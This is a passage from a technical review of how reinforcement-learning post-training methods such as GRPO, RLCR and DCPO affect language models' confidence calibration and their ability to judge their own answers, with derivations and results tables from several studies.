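- GRPO divides each difference by the standard deviation of its group, which turns them into +1 and −1. The average advantage becomes 0.7 − 0.3, or +0.4, and training makes the overconfident prediction more likely.

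The division discards the fact that a confident mistake loses far more reward than a confident success gains. On the synthetic task, GRPO drove every prediction to 1% or 99%, the lowest and highest values available. A category with a 55% chance and one with a 95% chance then got the same prediction, so AUROC fell along with calibration. Accuracy, which depends only on which side of 50% a prediction lies, was almost the same for all four algorithms.

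This narrows the claim in *Know When You're Wrong* (Xie, Liu and Yao, 2026) that PPO and GRPO cause overconfidence because they keep shifting probability towards any answer with even a small advantage. PPO does this, yet it stayed calibrated under an honest reward. With a right-or-wrong reward, however, even an unbiased algorithm would favour certainty, as the first table shows.

Xie and colleagues also compared three kinds of training on the same seven tasks, starting from Qwen3-4B-Instruct. For four classification tasks, confidence was the probability of the chosen label. For mathematics and trivia, it was the probability the model assigned to "Yes" when asked whether its own answer was correct.

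| Version | Accuracy | AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 78.2% | 0.806 | 0.163 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 82.0% | 0.879 | 0.034 |
| GRPO | 80.6% | 0.809 | 0.135 |
| DPO | 81.3% | 0.785 | 0.117 |

The study's abstract reports that GRPO and DPO degraded confidence, but on average GRPO left AUROC unchanged and lowered ECE. The researchers attribute the lower ECE to higher accuracy. Only DPO lowered the average AUROC, and its largest drop was on GSM8K, from 0.773 to 0.629. The DPO training pairs for solving those problems paired a correct solution with an empty response, so they did not train the model to prefer correct solutions to wrong ones.

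All three runs included practice at self-evaluation, and the starting model had already been through reinforcement learning, so the experiment is not a clean test of interference. The results fit the idea that the self-evaluation practice mattered. Under GRPO, AUROC rose on all three tasks where the model judged its own answers, but on the four classification tasks it barely rose on one and fell on the other three, with the largest drop from 0.750 to 0.700.

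### Rescaling as a test for lost information

The third premise of the interference thesis is that training destroys the information needed for judging. Temperature scaling offers a cheap first test. For a choice between two options whose logits differ by *d*, scaling by a constant *T* gives:

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-d/T}}$$

A temperature *T* above 1 moves every probability towards 50% but keeps them in the same order. If a single constant restores calibration, and the rescaled confidences still cover a wide range, then answers given with higher confidence must be right more often. In that case, post-training made the confidences too extreme but preserved their ranking.

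The RLHF-trained model that Kadavath and colleagues recalibrated passes this test. They rescaled by a constant of 2.5, which turns 99% confidence into 86% and 70% into 58% in a two-way choice, leaving much of the confidence range intact. They warned that more intensive reinforcement learning might cause distortions that rescaling can't fix.

The condition about range is essential because a large enough *T* can produce a low ECE from worthless confidences. *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* (2026) rescaled the stated confidence of an RLVR-trained model on MedQA, a test of medical questions, and found that the best *T* was about 47.9. This squeezed confidences between 50% and 100% into the range from 50% to 62%. Rescaling did not change the ranking of answers by confidence, so the model was no better at choosing which questions to leave unanswered.

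*Self-Calibrating Language Models via Test-Time Discriminative Distillation* (2026) calls this effect confidence compression. In that study, a Llama model's stated confidence had an AUROC of only 0.510, and rescaling could not have raised it. Adjusting the model's weights without graded answers raised it to 0.587. The network therefore still contained some of the missing information, but the model had not been using it to state its confidence.

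Confidences that look identical can also still rank answers by accuracy. After GRPO, the model of Xie and colleagues had an average confidence of 1.000, to three decimal places, in nine of ten equal groups of answers to BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions. Accuracy rose from 72% in the lowest-confidence group of those nine to 99% in the highest. The confidences differed in later decimal places, and rescaling could recover those differences. By contrast, *Rational Tuning of LLM Cascades via Probabilistic Modeling* (2025) reports exact ties. GPT-4o mini returned a raw confidence of exactly 1.0 on 45.7% of MMLU questions, and GPT-4o did so on 22.7%. A fitted correction brought GPT-4o's ECE below 5% on every benchmark, but no correction can rank the questions within such a tie.

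AUROC can also fall because the errors become harder to spot, even if the model is no worse at judging answers. This may have happened in the studies by Leng and colleagues and by Xie and colleagues, where each version of a model judged its own answers instead of a fixed answer set. The DPO model got only about 6% of GSM8K problems wrong, and those may have been the subtlest mistakes.

### Forecasts and choices

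Some researchers reply that the GPT-4 result is not a sign of damage, because a token probability means something different after reinforcement learning. In a base model it is a forecast of the next piece of text, while in a tuned model it is closer to a rule for choosing what to write. Someone who thinks answer A is 80% likely to be right and answer B 20% should answer A every time, and a tuned model that does so will put nearly 100% on A. That is overconfident as a forecast, but the model may still represent the 80% internally.

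On this view, developers should ask the tuned model how sure it is. In 2023, the confidence that ChatGPT, GPT-4 and Claude stated on trivia and science questions was typically better calibrated than their token probabilities. But stated confidence is also part of the model's output, so it will be accurate only if training rewards accurate reports or doesn't change how the model reports confidence. The reward models that Leng and colleagues tested failed to reward accurate reports and also changed how models reported confidence.

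The reply also doesn't hold for every method of measuring confidence. If one answer has a probability of 99.9% and another 99.99%, their logits still differ, but 50 samples drawn in either case will usually all be the same. Agreement among samples therefore stops ranking answers by confidence well before token probabilities do.

P(True) has the same difficulty, since "True" is also a token. If training rewards right verdicts, a model that thinks an answer has a 60% chance of being right does best by always accepting it. Xie and colleagues rewarded verdicts this way in their GRPO run, and the results on trivia closely fit this prediction. Before GRPO, the model's probability of "Yes" jumped from 23% for a group of answers that were right 24% of the time to 98% for a group that were right 34% of the time, so the model accepted many answers that were probably wrong. After GRPO, the probability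 still jumped, from 1% to 96%, but between groups that were right 44% and 67% of the time. The probabilities were still poor estimates of how often answers were right, but the model now said "Yes" mostly to answers that were more likely right than wrong.

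## The argument that accuracy and calibration gradients conflict

Post-training often makes a model overconfident, but that does not show that accuracy and calibration are incompatible goals for one set of weights. Ma and colleagues argue, with a proof, that the two goals pull an overconfident model's weights in opposing directions. If the proof applied to real training, it would support the second premise of the interference thesis, that generation training moves shared weights in a direction that hurts judging. But it compares the model's confidence after the weights change with its accuracy before the change, and the conflict disappears when both are measured afterward.

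### Conflicting gradients

A gradient has one number for each weight. Multiplying two gradients weight by weight and adding up the products gives their inner product. If it is negative, the gradients conflict, and a small step along one of them makes the other objective worse.

Suppose a network has only two weights. The gradient for accuracy is (2, 1) and the gradient for calibration is (−1, 1). Their inner product is 2 × (−1) + 1 × 1, or −1, so they conflict. Yu, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient Surgery for Multi-Task Learning*, proposed a remedy called PCGrad, which removes from each gradient the part that opposes the other:

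$$g_1 \leftarrow g_1 - \frac{g_1 \cdot g_2}{\lVert g_2 \rVert^2}\, g_2 \quad \text{if } g_1 \cdot g_2 < 0$$

In the example, the accuracy gradient becomes (1.5, 1.5), which has an inner product of zero with the calibration gradient. PCGrad treats the calibration gradient the same way, then updates the parameters using the sum of the two results.

However, ordinary training would have improved both objectives here anyway. The plain sum of the original gradients is (1, 2), and its inner product is 4 with the accuracy gradient and 1 with the calibration gradient. Yu and colleagues say that conflict is not harmful on its own. They expect harm when one gradient is also much larger than the other and the objectives curve sharply, so that a step improves the dominant task less, and worsens the other more, than the gradients would suggest. If the accuracy gradient were ten times as large, the sum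 would be (19, 11), its inner product with the calibration gradient would be −8, and calibration would get worse.

PCGrad produced large gains in some experiments, including an absolute improvement of more than 30% in multi-task reinforcement learning. Later work questioned the explanation for these gains. *Conflict-Averse Gradient Descent for Multi-task Learning* (2021) notes that PCGrad works well only if it projects the gradients in random order, which suggests that removing the conflicting part is not always right. According to *Gradient Vaccine* (2020), PCGrad implicitly assumes that zero is the right target for the inner product of any two tasks' gradients. Kurin, De Palma and colleagues (2022), in *In Defense of the Unitary Scalarization for Deep Multi-Task Learning*, found that simply adding up the losses, with standard regularisation, matched or beat the specialised methods. They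 suggest that those methods may work partly by regularising the network.

A negative inner product between the gradients also describes only one small step from the current weights. Two objectives can conflict for much of training and still both end up high, so proving that they conflict does not prove that the final model must sacrifice one of them.

### Why outcome rewards might produce certainty

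Ma and colleagues begin with ordinary RLVR, which has no calibration objective. For one question, let π(*y*) be the probability that the model writes the complete response *y*, and let *R*(*y*) be 1 if the response is right and 0 if it is wrong. The model's expected accuracy on the question is

$$A = \sum_y \pi(y)\,R(y)$$

Their proposition is that, unless training also rewards variety, any optimal solution puts all the probability on a single right response. Their proof is that *A* is a linear function of the probabilities, and a linear function reaches its maximum at a corner of the set of possible distributions, where one response has probability 1.

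This proves less than the proposition claims, because the reward permits collapse onto a single response but doesn't require it. A linear function can reach its maximum along a whole edge, and according to the proof in the paper's appendix, any distribution over right responses earns the full reward. If a problem has three correct solutions, a model that writes each of them a third of the time earns the same reward as one that always writes the same one.

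A model that is certain of a correct response is not overconfident, so Ma and colleagues add that a network's outputs change smoothly with its input while correctness can change abruptly. They conclude that a model certain of its answers to training questions will stay nearly certain on similar questions that it gets wrong. This is plausible, but it concerns the probability that the model writes a response. A model could write the same solution every time and still say, when asked, that it may be wrong.

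### The conflict proposition line by line

The main proposition adds a confidence score φ(*y*) between 0 and 1 to each response. The model's average confidence on the question is

$$C = \sum_y \pi(y)\,\phi(y)$$

The calibration objective is the negative of a loss that grows with *C* whenever *C* exceeds *A*. The squared gap, (*C* − *A*)², is the simplest example. The derivation then has five steps:

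1. Let *g*(*y*) be the gradient of log π(*y*), the direction in weight space that makes response *y* more probable. Because the probabilities always add up to one, the average of *g* over the model's responses is zero.
2. The gradient of accuracy is the average of *R* × *g*. Since *g* averages to zero, subtracting the constant *A* from *R* changes nothing, so the gradient is also the average of (*R* − *A*) × *g*.
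3. By the same reasoning, the gradient of average confidence is the average of (φ − *C*) × *g*.
4. An overconfident model can reduce the loss by lowering *C*. The calibration gradient is therefore the gradient of average confidence multiplied by a negative number, which for the squared gap is −2(*C* − *A*).
5. The inner product of the gradients in steps 2 and 3 equals the covariance of *R* and φ, which is positive if right responses tend to have higher confidence. Multiplying by the negative number from step 4 makes the result negative:

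$$\langle \nabla A, \nabla J_{\text{cal}} \rangle = -2(C-A)\,\text{Cov}(R,\phi) < 0$$

If a model is more confident in its right answers than in its wrong ones, making right answers more common raises its average confidence, but calibrating an overconfident model requires lowering that average.

Step 5 uses an inner product based on the Fisher information matrix, which measures an update by how much it changes the response probabilities instead of the weights. The result equals the covariance if training can adjust the probability of every response independently. A real network has far more possible responses than weights, so changing one probability changes many others. The true inner product then depends on which changes the weights can produce, and its sign may differ from the covariance's.

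### Testing the premises

The proposition assumes that the model is overconfident on the question at hand, which is often true of stated confidence in hard mathematics. But in the squared-gap formula, the conflict is proportional to *C* − *A*. It vanishes when the two are equal and reverses if the model becomes underconfident, so a trade-off of this kind should fade as training corrects the overconfidence.

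The proposition also requires a positive covariance between confidence and correctness. If a model states 95% for every response, the covariance is zero and there is no conflict, however overconfident the model is. In the Qwen3-8B model that Ma and colleagues trained with GRPO, stated confidence barely distinguished correct from incorrect responses. Its average AUROC was 0.532, and on the MATH-500 test it was 0.475, slightly worse than guessing. These figures pool many questions, while the proposition concerns responses to a single question, but they suggest that the covariance was small in the model whose overconfidence the theory is meant to address.

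The calibration loss depends on both accuracy and confidence, and both change when the weights change. The argument's least visible premise is in step 4, which includes only the change in confidence and so treats the target, accuracy, as fixed.

A small example, not from the paper, shows what this omits. Suppose a model gives either a right answer with confidence 0.9 or a wrong answer with confidence 0.7, each with probability 0.5. Training then raises the probability of the right answer to 0.6.

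| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| Average confidence | 0.80 | 0.82 |
| Gap from the old accuracy | 0.30 | 0.32 |
| Gap from the current accuracy | 0.30 | 0.22 |

Calibration gets worse when measured against the old accuracy, as the proposition predicts, but improves when measured against the model's new accuracy, because accuracy rose by 0.10 and average confidence by only 0.02.

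The same holds in general for the squared gap, provided the confidence attached to each response does not depend on the weights. Including the change in accuracy adds a term to the calibration gradient, and the inner product becomes

$$\langle \nabla A, \nabla J_{\text{cal}} \rangle = 2(C-A)\,\bigl[\text{Var}(R) - \text{Cov}(R,\phi)\bigr]$$

The variance of *R* is *A*(1 − *A*). The covariance is *A*(1 − *A*) times the difference in average confidence between right and wrong responses. Since confidence lies between 0 and 1, that difference is at most 1, so the covariance cannot exceed the variance. They are equal only if every right response has confidence 1 and every wrong one has confidence 0, and such a model is not overconfident. The inner product is therefore positive for an overconfident model that gets some answers right and some wrong. In the example, the inner product is −0.03 with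 the target fixed and +0.12 with the target moving.

A developer can hold the target fixed by measuring accuracy on a batch of responses and treating the result as a constant. The gradients then do conflict for that step. But the next batch has a new, higher target, so the apparent loss of calibration does not accumulate.

Removing the conflict this way doesn't show that generation training is safe for self-evaluation. The calculation holds the confidence in each response fixed, but interference would make the model worse at judging a given answer. If confidence depends on the weights, as P(True) does, the gradient of average confidence has another term, which the proposition leaves out. This term reflects changes in the model's confidence in an answer, separate from changes in how often it gives that answer, and those changes could damage or repair its judgement.

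### How a combined reward penalises correct reasoning

There is a simpler explanation for why training for accuracy and calibration together can cost accuracy. RLCR, the method introduced in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, has the model state a confidence *q* after its answer and subtracts the squared error of that confidence from the usual reward:

$$r = R - (q - R)^2$$

At the same stated confidence *q*, a right answer earns 2*q* more reward than a wrong one. For an overconfident model that states 0.9, the difference is 1.8, compared with 1 under plain RLVR, so at this stage the calibration term reinforces accuracy.

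The conflict comes from applying one reward to every token in a response. Suppose a model answers a question four times, gets it right each time, and states confidences of 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.6. Under plain RLVR, all the rewards are equal and the question has no effect on training. Under RLCR, the rewards are 0.99, 0.99, 0.99 and 0.84. GRPO gives the last response an advantage of −1.73 because of its lower stated confidence, and makes all of its tokens less probable, including the correct reasoning.

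### Separate rewards on the same weights

Ma and colleagues address this with Decoupled Calibration Policy Optimization (DCPO). The model writes its reasoning and answer, then a marker, then its confidence. Training proceeds as follows:

1. The model samples eight responses to a question, and an automatic check grades the answers.
2. Each response gets a target confidence, halfway between its own grade and the group's accuracy. If four of the eight answers are right, the target is 0.75 for the right ones and 0.25 for the wrong ones.
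3. The reward for the answer is 1 or 0, as in plain RLVR. The reward for the confidence is minus its distance from the target, so a wrong answer with a stated confidence of 0.9 gets −0.65.
4. GRPO converts each kind of reward into advantages separately. The answer's advantage applies only to the tokens before the marker, and the confidence's advantage only to the tokens after it.

The group's accuracy is a steadier target than a single grade, because averaging eight results reduces the variance to an eighth. Each response's own grade trains the model to distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

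The method separates the reasoning tokens from the confidence tokens, but the same weights produce both. The gradient from the confidence tokens runs back through every layer that also produces the reasoning, so either kind of update can change both abilities. Ma and colleagues describe the two kinds of supervision as not affecting each other, but this is true only of the rewards.

Their theorem that the decoupled confidence will match accuracy also doesn't cover the reward they use. It assumes a strictly proper scoring rule, which is optimised only by reporting the true probability, and absolute distance is not one. Suppose the model answers a question correctly 70% of the time and cannot tell its right answers from its wrong ones. The targets are 0.85 for the right answers and 0.35 for the wrong ones. Always stating 0.85 gives an average error of 0.15, while always stating the true probability,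 0.70, gives 0.21, so the reward favours overconfidence on this question.

### Results on Qwen3-8B

Ma and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B, with its long reasoning mode off, for about 120 steps on the DeepScaleR mathematics dataset. They tested it on MATH-500 and on two years each of the AIME and AMC competitions. In the table, accuracy and ECE are averages over all five tests.

| Method | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC, MATH-500 | AUROC, AIME 2024 | AUROC, AIME 2025 |
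|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 46.4% | 0.435 | 0.566 | 0.674 | 0.612 |
| GRPO | 57.4% | 0.372 | 0.475 | 0.556 | 0.568 |
| GRPO with a post-hoc classifier | 60.4% | 0.271 | 0.524 | 0.642 | 0.523 |
| RLCR | 56.5% | 0.139 | 0.782 | 0.823 | 0.621 |
| DCPO | 60.8% | 0.128 | 0.861 | 0.914 | 0.951 |

All the rows except the classifier's use stated confidence. GRPO raised accuracy by 11 points and improved ECE, but average AUROC fell from 0.609 to 0.532. If the model was overconfident throughout, its average confidence rose from about 90% to 95%, so ECE improved only because accuracy rose faster. Only the fall in AUROC resembles interference. But each version judged its own answers, so the later model's errors may have been harder to detect, and the starting AUROC was already poor.

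Sequence probability showed a similar pattern, with ECE falling from 0.311 to 0.248 and AUROC from 0.796 to 0.749. But Ma and colleagues report that overconfidence rose from 0.312 to 0.362 on their measure, which counts only the overconfident bins. As they define it, this measure is the sum of some of the terms in ECE, so it cannot exceed ECE, yet 0.362 is well above 0.248. The published values must come from a different formula, which makes the rise hard to interpret.

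RLCR improved calibration far more than GRPO did, but its accuracy was lower. The fairer estimate of the accuracy gap is 3.9 points, which compares each model under the kind of prompt it was trained on. RLCR was trained with prompts that asked for a confidence, and GRPO was trained without them. The GRPO model scored 60.4% without that request and 57.4% with it, and the gap is only 0.9 points if the lower score is used. By the same standard, DCPO only matched GRPO's accuracy.

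The pattern held in two other models. With Qwen3-14B, average accuracy over the five tests was 64.3% for GRPO, 59.8% for RLCR and 64.5% for DCPO. With Llama-3.1-8B, the averages were 14.1%, 10.6% and 14.1%. RLCR and DCPO had nearly equal ECE in both models, so DCPO's higher accuracy did not come with worse calibration.

The study also removed parts of DCPO one at a time.

| Version of DCPO | Accuracy | ECE |
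|---|---|---|
| Complete | 60.8% | 0.128 |
| Accuracy and confidence optimised together | 57.3% | 0.258 |
| Target uses only the group's accuracy | 60.5% | 0.209 |
| Target uses only the response's own grade | 58.7% | 0.138 |
| Calibration trained off-policy | 56.3% | 0.223 |

Optimising accuracy and calibration together lowered accuracy by 3.5 points and doubled ECE, although the network had the same weights and tasks. RLCR also combines the two goals, but its ECE was only 0.139, so combining them does not always ruin calibration. The accuracy differences are also fairly noisy, since each AIME test has only 30 problems.

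### Whether training destroyed the internal signal

The post-hoc classifier averaged an AUROC of only 0.575. Ma and colleagues infer that RLVR distorts the model's internal representation too much for a later correction to help. But their classifier's inputs were the log-probabilities of the 20 most likely tokens, not the internal representation. Its training target was the model's average accuracy on each question, so it wasn't trained to distinguish right answers from wrong ones to the same question.

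Ni, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Experience, Separate Learning*, ran a better test of the same idea. They trained Qwen3-8B with GRPO on the same collection of problems, then trained a small network on the finished model's responses to predict each response's own grade from its hidden states. This network reached an average AUROC of 0.872 on the same five tests. A second version, the companion, learned from the responses the model had produced during GRPO and reached 0.896. Companions trained on responses up to one stage of GRPO and tested on the model from another stage had AUROCs between 0.869 and 0.893.

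This is strong evidence against a general loss of information during this training run. An old companion could still decode the signal, so it survived in roughly the same form. As with other probes, some of the signal may reflect the difficulty of the question instead of the quality of the answer.

### Two later re-tests

Ni and colleagues also repeated the comparison of GRPO, RLCR and DCPO. Fan, Gao and colleagues (2026) independently repeated it in *Beyond Verbalized Confidence*, with three training runs per method and seven sets of mathematics problems. The table gives accuracy and the ECE and AUROC of stated confidence for each study.

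| Method | Ni and colleagues | Fan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 47.3%, 0.508, 0.631 | 43.9%, 0.472, 0.644 |
| GRPO | 60.2%, 0.339, 0.723 | 70.6%, 0.199, 0.775 |
| RLCR | 53.9%, 0.105, 0.857 | 68.2%, 0.159, 0.831 |
| DCPO | 58.8%, 0.139, 0.831 | 72.2%, 0.217, 0.848 |

GRPO improved all three measures, including AUROC, in both studies. The fall in AUROC that Ma and colleagues found is therefore not a consistent result of training this model on right-or-wrong rewards. Fan and colleagues also saw AUROC rise on programming problems, from 0.690 to 0.753, although it varied considerably between runs.

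A more consistent finding is that RLCR is less accurate than GRPO, as it was in both re-tests. *The Illusion of Certainty* (2026) reports a larger gap for Qwen3-8B on science questions, where RLCR scored 65.8% and GRPO 74.5%.

DCPO's advantages only partly held up in the two re-tests. It ranked answers by confidence better than GRPO in both, but Fan and colleagues found no improvement in ECE on mathematics, and Ni and colleagues found a loss of accuracy. Ni and colleagues' GRPO model scored 63.8% when the prompt did not ask for a confidence, five points more than DCPO. Separate rewards may therefore reduce the harm from joint training without always eliminating it.

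### Other explanations for the same overconfidence

A model can stay overconfident under a calibration reward even if accuracy and calibration do not conflict. A model trained with reinforcement learning learns only from the responses it samples, and it may rarely sample low confidence values. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* reports that three models stated a confidence below 0.5 in fewer than 5% of their responses before training. It also proves that the gradient for each confidence value is proportional to the probability of sampling it. For example, if a model has a 40% chance of being right and states a confidence of either 0.95 or 0.3, then 0.3 earns a better reward on average. But if the model states 0.3 only 2% of the time, the gradient towards it is about 13 times weaker than if it stated the two values equally often.

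In their RLCR run on Qwen3-8B, the calibration reward lowered ECE but did not improve AUROC. The trained model's confidence also fell too little on harder problems. Its success rate was 39.1% lower on MinervaMath than on MATH-500, but its average confidence was only 9.7% lower. A model that only shifts between a few common confidence values would produce these results.

*Calibration-Aware Policy Optimization for Reasoning LLMs* (Wang, Lou and colleagues, 2026) gives a different account, concerning how sequence probability ranks answers. The paper shows that GRPO, without its division by the standard deviation, raises the average gap between the log-probabilities of right and wrong answers to the same question. A larger average gap does not guarantee a better ranking. Suppose three pairs of answers each have a gap of 1, so every right answer ranks above its wrong partner. If training changes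 the gaps to 10, −1 and −1, the average rises from 1 to about 2.7, but only one pair is still in the right order.

In their experiments on Qwen2.5-Math models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, the ranking got steadily worse during GRPO as accuracy improved. They then replaced the advantage with one that gives most weight to pairs in the wrong order and little to pairs the model already ranks correctly. They also excluded right answers that were very improbable under the starting model and wrong answers that were very probable under it. The new method prevented the decline and matched or exceeded GRPO's accuracy. This is evidence that plain GRPO can damage a confidence signal, although the signal here is sequence probability, which generation training changes directly. The result also shows that accuracy can improve without this damage.

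### Reward assignment and shared weights

DCPO, like RLCR, uses one network for both answering and judging. In experiments by Ma and colleagues, assigning the accuracy and calibration rewards to different tokens recovered the accuracy that joint optimisation had lost and improved calibration. Separating the rewards should not have helped much if sharing weights made the two goals incompatible. The result therefore suggests that the conflict comes from how training assigns the reward, not from weight sharing itself.

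The companion that Ni and colleagues trained has its own weights and never changes the model that answers. It had better ECE and AUROC than DCPO with no loss of accuracy, which could support the opposite conclusion, but the separate weights may not be the reason. The companion was trained on labels of whether each response was right, while DCPO had to find good confidence values by trying them. The companion also reads the answering model's hidden states, so it still depends on features that generation training shaped.

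Fan and colleagues used the same network to answer and to judge its answers, but changed how they trained its confidence. Their method, CREDO, reads confidence from the relative probabilities of two reserved tokens and adjusts it by direct regression towards a target like DCPO's. CREDO had higher accuracy and lower ECE than GRPO, RLCR and DCPO on both mathematics and programming. In one run on mathematics, it reached 75.3% accuracy, an ECE of 0.094 and an AUROC of 0.933. Some of the accuracy came from another feature, which gives more weight to responses whose outcome differs from the model's confidence. But accuracy on mathematics also fell when the researchers removed the regression, so training the shared weights to judge answers did not make the answers less accurate.

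Training one ability can still damage another when they share parameters. The off-policy version of DCPO scored 56.3%, 4.5 points below the complete method, and Ma and colleagues suggest that its calibration training disrupted reasoning the model had already learned. If so, training the model to judge its answers made it worse at answering, which is the reverse of interference. A conflict between two objectives cannot settle the interference thesis, because plain RLVR has only one objective.

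## What training a model only to solve problems does to its checking

The most direct test of the interference thesis is to reward a model only for its answers and compare its judging before and after training. Several teams have done this with small open models. In the one study that used a fixed answer set, judging improved at one model size, got worse at another and hardly changed at the third, so better solving did not reliably bring better checking. In another study, models accepted nearly all of their own answers after training on solutions. Training only on verdicts matched ordinary training on solutions in one study and damaged answering in another.

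### Rewarding only solutions

*Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* trained two copies of each of three instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 models, with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters, on mathematics problems for 1,000 steps of GRPO. One copy was rewarded only for correct solutions, the other only for correctly judging its own solutions. To test judging, the researchers had a different model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, write solutions to benchmark problems, and each version labeled every solution correct or incorrect. The table shows the share of correct labels before and after training only to solve problems.

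| Model size | Before | After | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 45.58% | 45.95% | +0.37 |
| 3B | 59.82% | 55.19% | −4.63 |
| 7B | 64.46% | 68.84% | +4.38 |

The three changes average 0.04 points. The smallest model's result is uninformative because the model had little skill to lose. Both times, it got fewer verdicts right than the 50% expected from random guessing.

The 3-billion-parameter model's loss looks like interference because the answers stayed the same while the verdicts got worse. But if most of the DeepSeek model's solutions were right, a judge's score would fall if it merely became stricter and rise if it became more lenient. That could explain the loss at 3 billion parameters and the gain at 7 billion. Separate acceptance rates for right and wrong solutions would show whether it does. The models had also been through post-training before the experiment began, so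 the "before" column doesn't show how well a model judges without any generation training.

The researchers also had the 1.5-billion-parameter model judge its own solutions. The model wrote several solutions to each problem, and a majority vote selected the most common answer. In a second version of the vote, the model also judged each solution, and the final choice depended on both the votes and the verdicts. The table gives the accuracy of the plain vote, then the accuracy with verdicts.

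| Version | AIME 2025 | MATH500 | OlympiadBench | Minerva |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 3.3%, 3.3% | 52.2%, 52.4% | 22.4%, 22.3% | 14.3%, 10.7% |
| Trained on solutions | 0.0%, 0.0% | 54.2%, 53.0% | 23.4%, 23.6% | 15.8%, 13.6% |
| Trained on verdicts | 3.3%, 6.7% | 55.2%, 56.4% | 25.8%, 27.2% | 16.2%, 16.2% |

The starting model's verdicts lowered accuracy by 0.9 points on average, and they were about as unhelpful after training on solutions, when they lowered it by 0.8 points. After training on verdicts, they raised it by an average of 1.5 points, although the gain on AIME 2025 amounts to one problem out of 30. Training on solutions raised this model's plain majority-vote accuracy by only one or two points on three of the tests and lowered it on the fourth. The training was therefore mild, which limits how much damage to checking the experiment could reveal.

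A model can also check its work while solving a problem. To measure this, the researchers collected the 7-billion-parameter model's reasoning on 1,545 problems, had GPT-4.1 rewrite the opening steps to include mistakes, and asked each version of the model to continue from there. A model that reached the right answer must have noticed the mistake or worked around it. Training on solutions improved the success rate only marginally, while training on verdicts improved it substantially. Checking did not keep pace with solving in any of these three tests, but only the 3-billion-parameter model's verdicts clearly got worse.

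### Judging their own answers after training

In *Trust, But Verify*, Liu, Liang and colleagues (2025) ran a similar comparison starting from base models, where training on solutions makes a much larger difference. They trained Qwen2.5 in the same three sizes with PPO for 96 steps, using 8,523 of the harder problems from the MATH collection. Each model then solved problems from five tests and judged its own solutions. It had to give each solution the same score as the automatic check, which gave 1 for a right answer, −0.5 for a wrong one and −1 for an answer outside the required box.

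| Model size | Problems solved, before and after | Right verdicts, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 1.1%, 24.0% | 20.2%, 26.8% |
| 3B | 14.1%, 32.5% | 25.3%, 35.8% |
| 7B | 17.5%, 41.7% | 50.5%, 46.6% |

After training, all three models scored only 3 to 5 points better at judging than a judge that approved everything, compared with 11 to 33 points better before training. A judge that approved everything would be right exactly as often as the solver was. Without this comparison, judging seems to have improved in the two smaller models and declined in the largest.

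The separate tests make the change easier to see. These are the 7-billion-parameter model's results.

| Test | Solved before | Right verdicts before | Solved after | Right verdicts after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 38.3% | 58.4% | 74.5% | 75.9% |
| AMC 2023 | 21.9% | 51.5% | 51.3% | 56.5% |
| OlympiadBench | 13.2% | 48.4% | 36.7% | 41.6% |
| Minerva | 11.9% | 48.4% | 34.2% | 37.3% |
| AIME 2024 | 2.1% | 45.9% | 12.1% | 21.7% |

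With *a* for the share of problems solved, the share of right verdicts is:

$$\text{right verdicts} = a \cdot \text{TPR} + (1-a)(1-\text{FPR})$$

If the two rates are the same on every test, this is a straight line in *a*, and fitting a line to the five tests gives a rough estimate of both. Before training, the model approved about 80% of its right answers and gave the correct score to about 44% of its wrong ones. After training, those figures were about 98% and 10%. The true rates surely vary between tests. The model also got no credit for rejecting a wrong answer if it chose the wrong negative score, so it may have caught more errors than these estimates imply. Still, a shift this large towards over-acceptance is hard to explain as noise.

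Its cause is less clear. Training removes crude errors first, such as leaving the answer out of the box, so the remaining errors may have been harder to catch. Training also taught the models to follow the required format, so better-formatted verdicts may account for some of the smaller models' apparent improvement. Testing every version on the same answers would separate these explanations, but Liu and colleagues tested each version only on its own.

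Their results rule out one explanation, that a network of this size is too small to learn both solving and checking. When they rewarded correct verdicts as well as correct solutions, 69.2% of the 7-billion-parameter model's verdicts were right, and it solved 42.9% of the problems, slightly more than when they rewarded solutions alone.

### Different kinds of generation training

Mathematics may not be representative, because other tasks train other habits. *To Mix or To Merge* (2026) compared five kinds of generation training on one model. The researchers first fine-tuned Qwen3-4B-Base on about 14 million examples. They then used GRPO to train one copy each on mathematics, programming, science questions, instruction following and tool use for 400 steps, and a sixth copy on a mixture of all five for 1,000 steps.

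Each model judged its own responses in two ways. It saw either only the final answer, or only the reasoning, in which case it had to say whether the reasoning was enough to support a right answer. Both prompts included an instruction not to solve the problem. The table gives average scores over four tests.

| Reinforcement learning on | Judging the final answer | Judging the reasoning |
|---|---|---|
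| Nothing (fine-tuned model) | 71.8 | 83.3 |
| Mathematics | 76.8 | 77.0 |
| Programming | 73.9 | 77.5 |
| Science | 75.4 | 83.2 |
| Instruction following | 77.4 | 79.0 |
| Tool use | 77.1 | 91.1 |
| All five mixed | 73.9 | 58.1 |

Among the trained models, those that solved problems better tended to judge final answers better (a correlation of 0.63) and reasoning worse (−0.53). The researchers conclude that judging answers improves naturally with generation, while judging reasoning can get worse.

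The first half of that conclusion is doubtful, because more of the answers that the better solvers judged were correct. On AIME 2024, training on mathematics raised the share of problems solved from 56.0% to 77.7% and the score for judging final answers from 72.9 to 81.2. If that score is the percentage of correct verdicts, the model scored about 17 points higher than a judge that approves every answer would before training, and less than 4 points higher afterwards.

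Most of the drop in the average score for judging reasoning came from graduate-level science questions, where the score fell from 73.4 to 56.2 even though the model's own accuracy rose from 42.7% to 58.5%. Training on mathematics slightly improved the model's judgement of mathematical reasoning, from 91.8 to 93.8. The interference thesis predicts that a model's answers can improve while its judgement on the same questions gets worse, but here too the responses being judged changed along with the judge.

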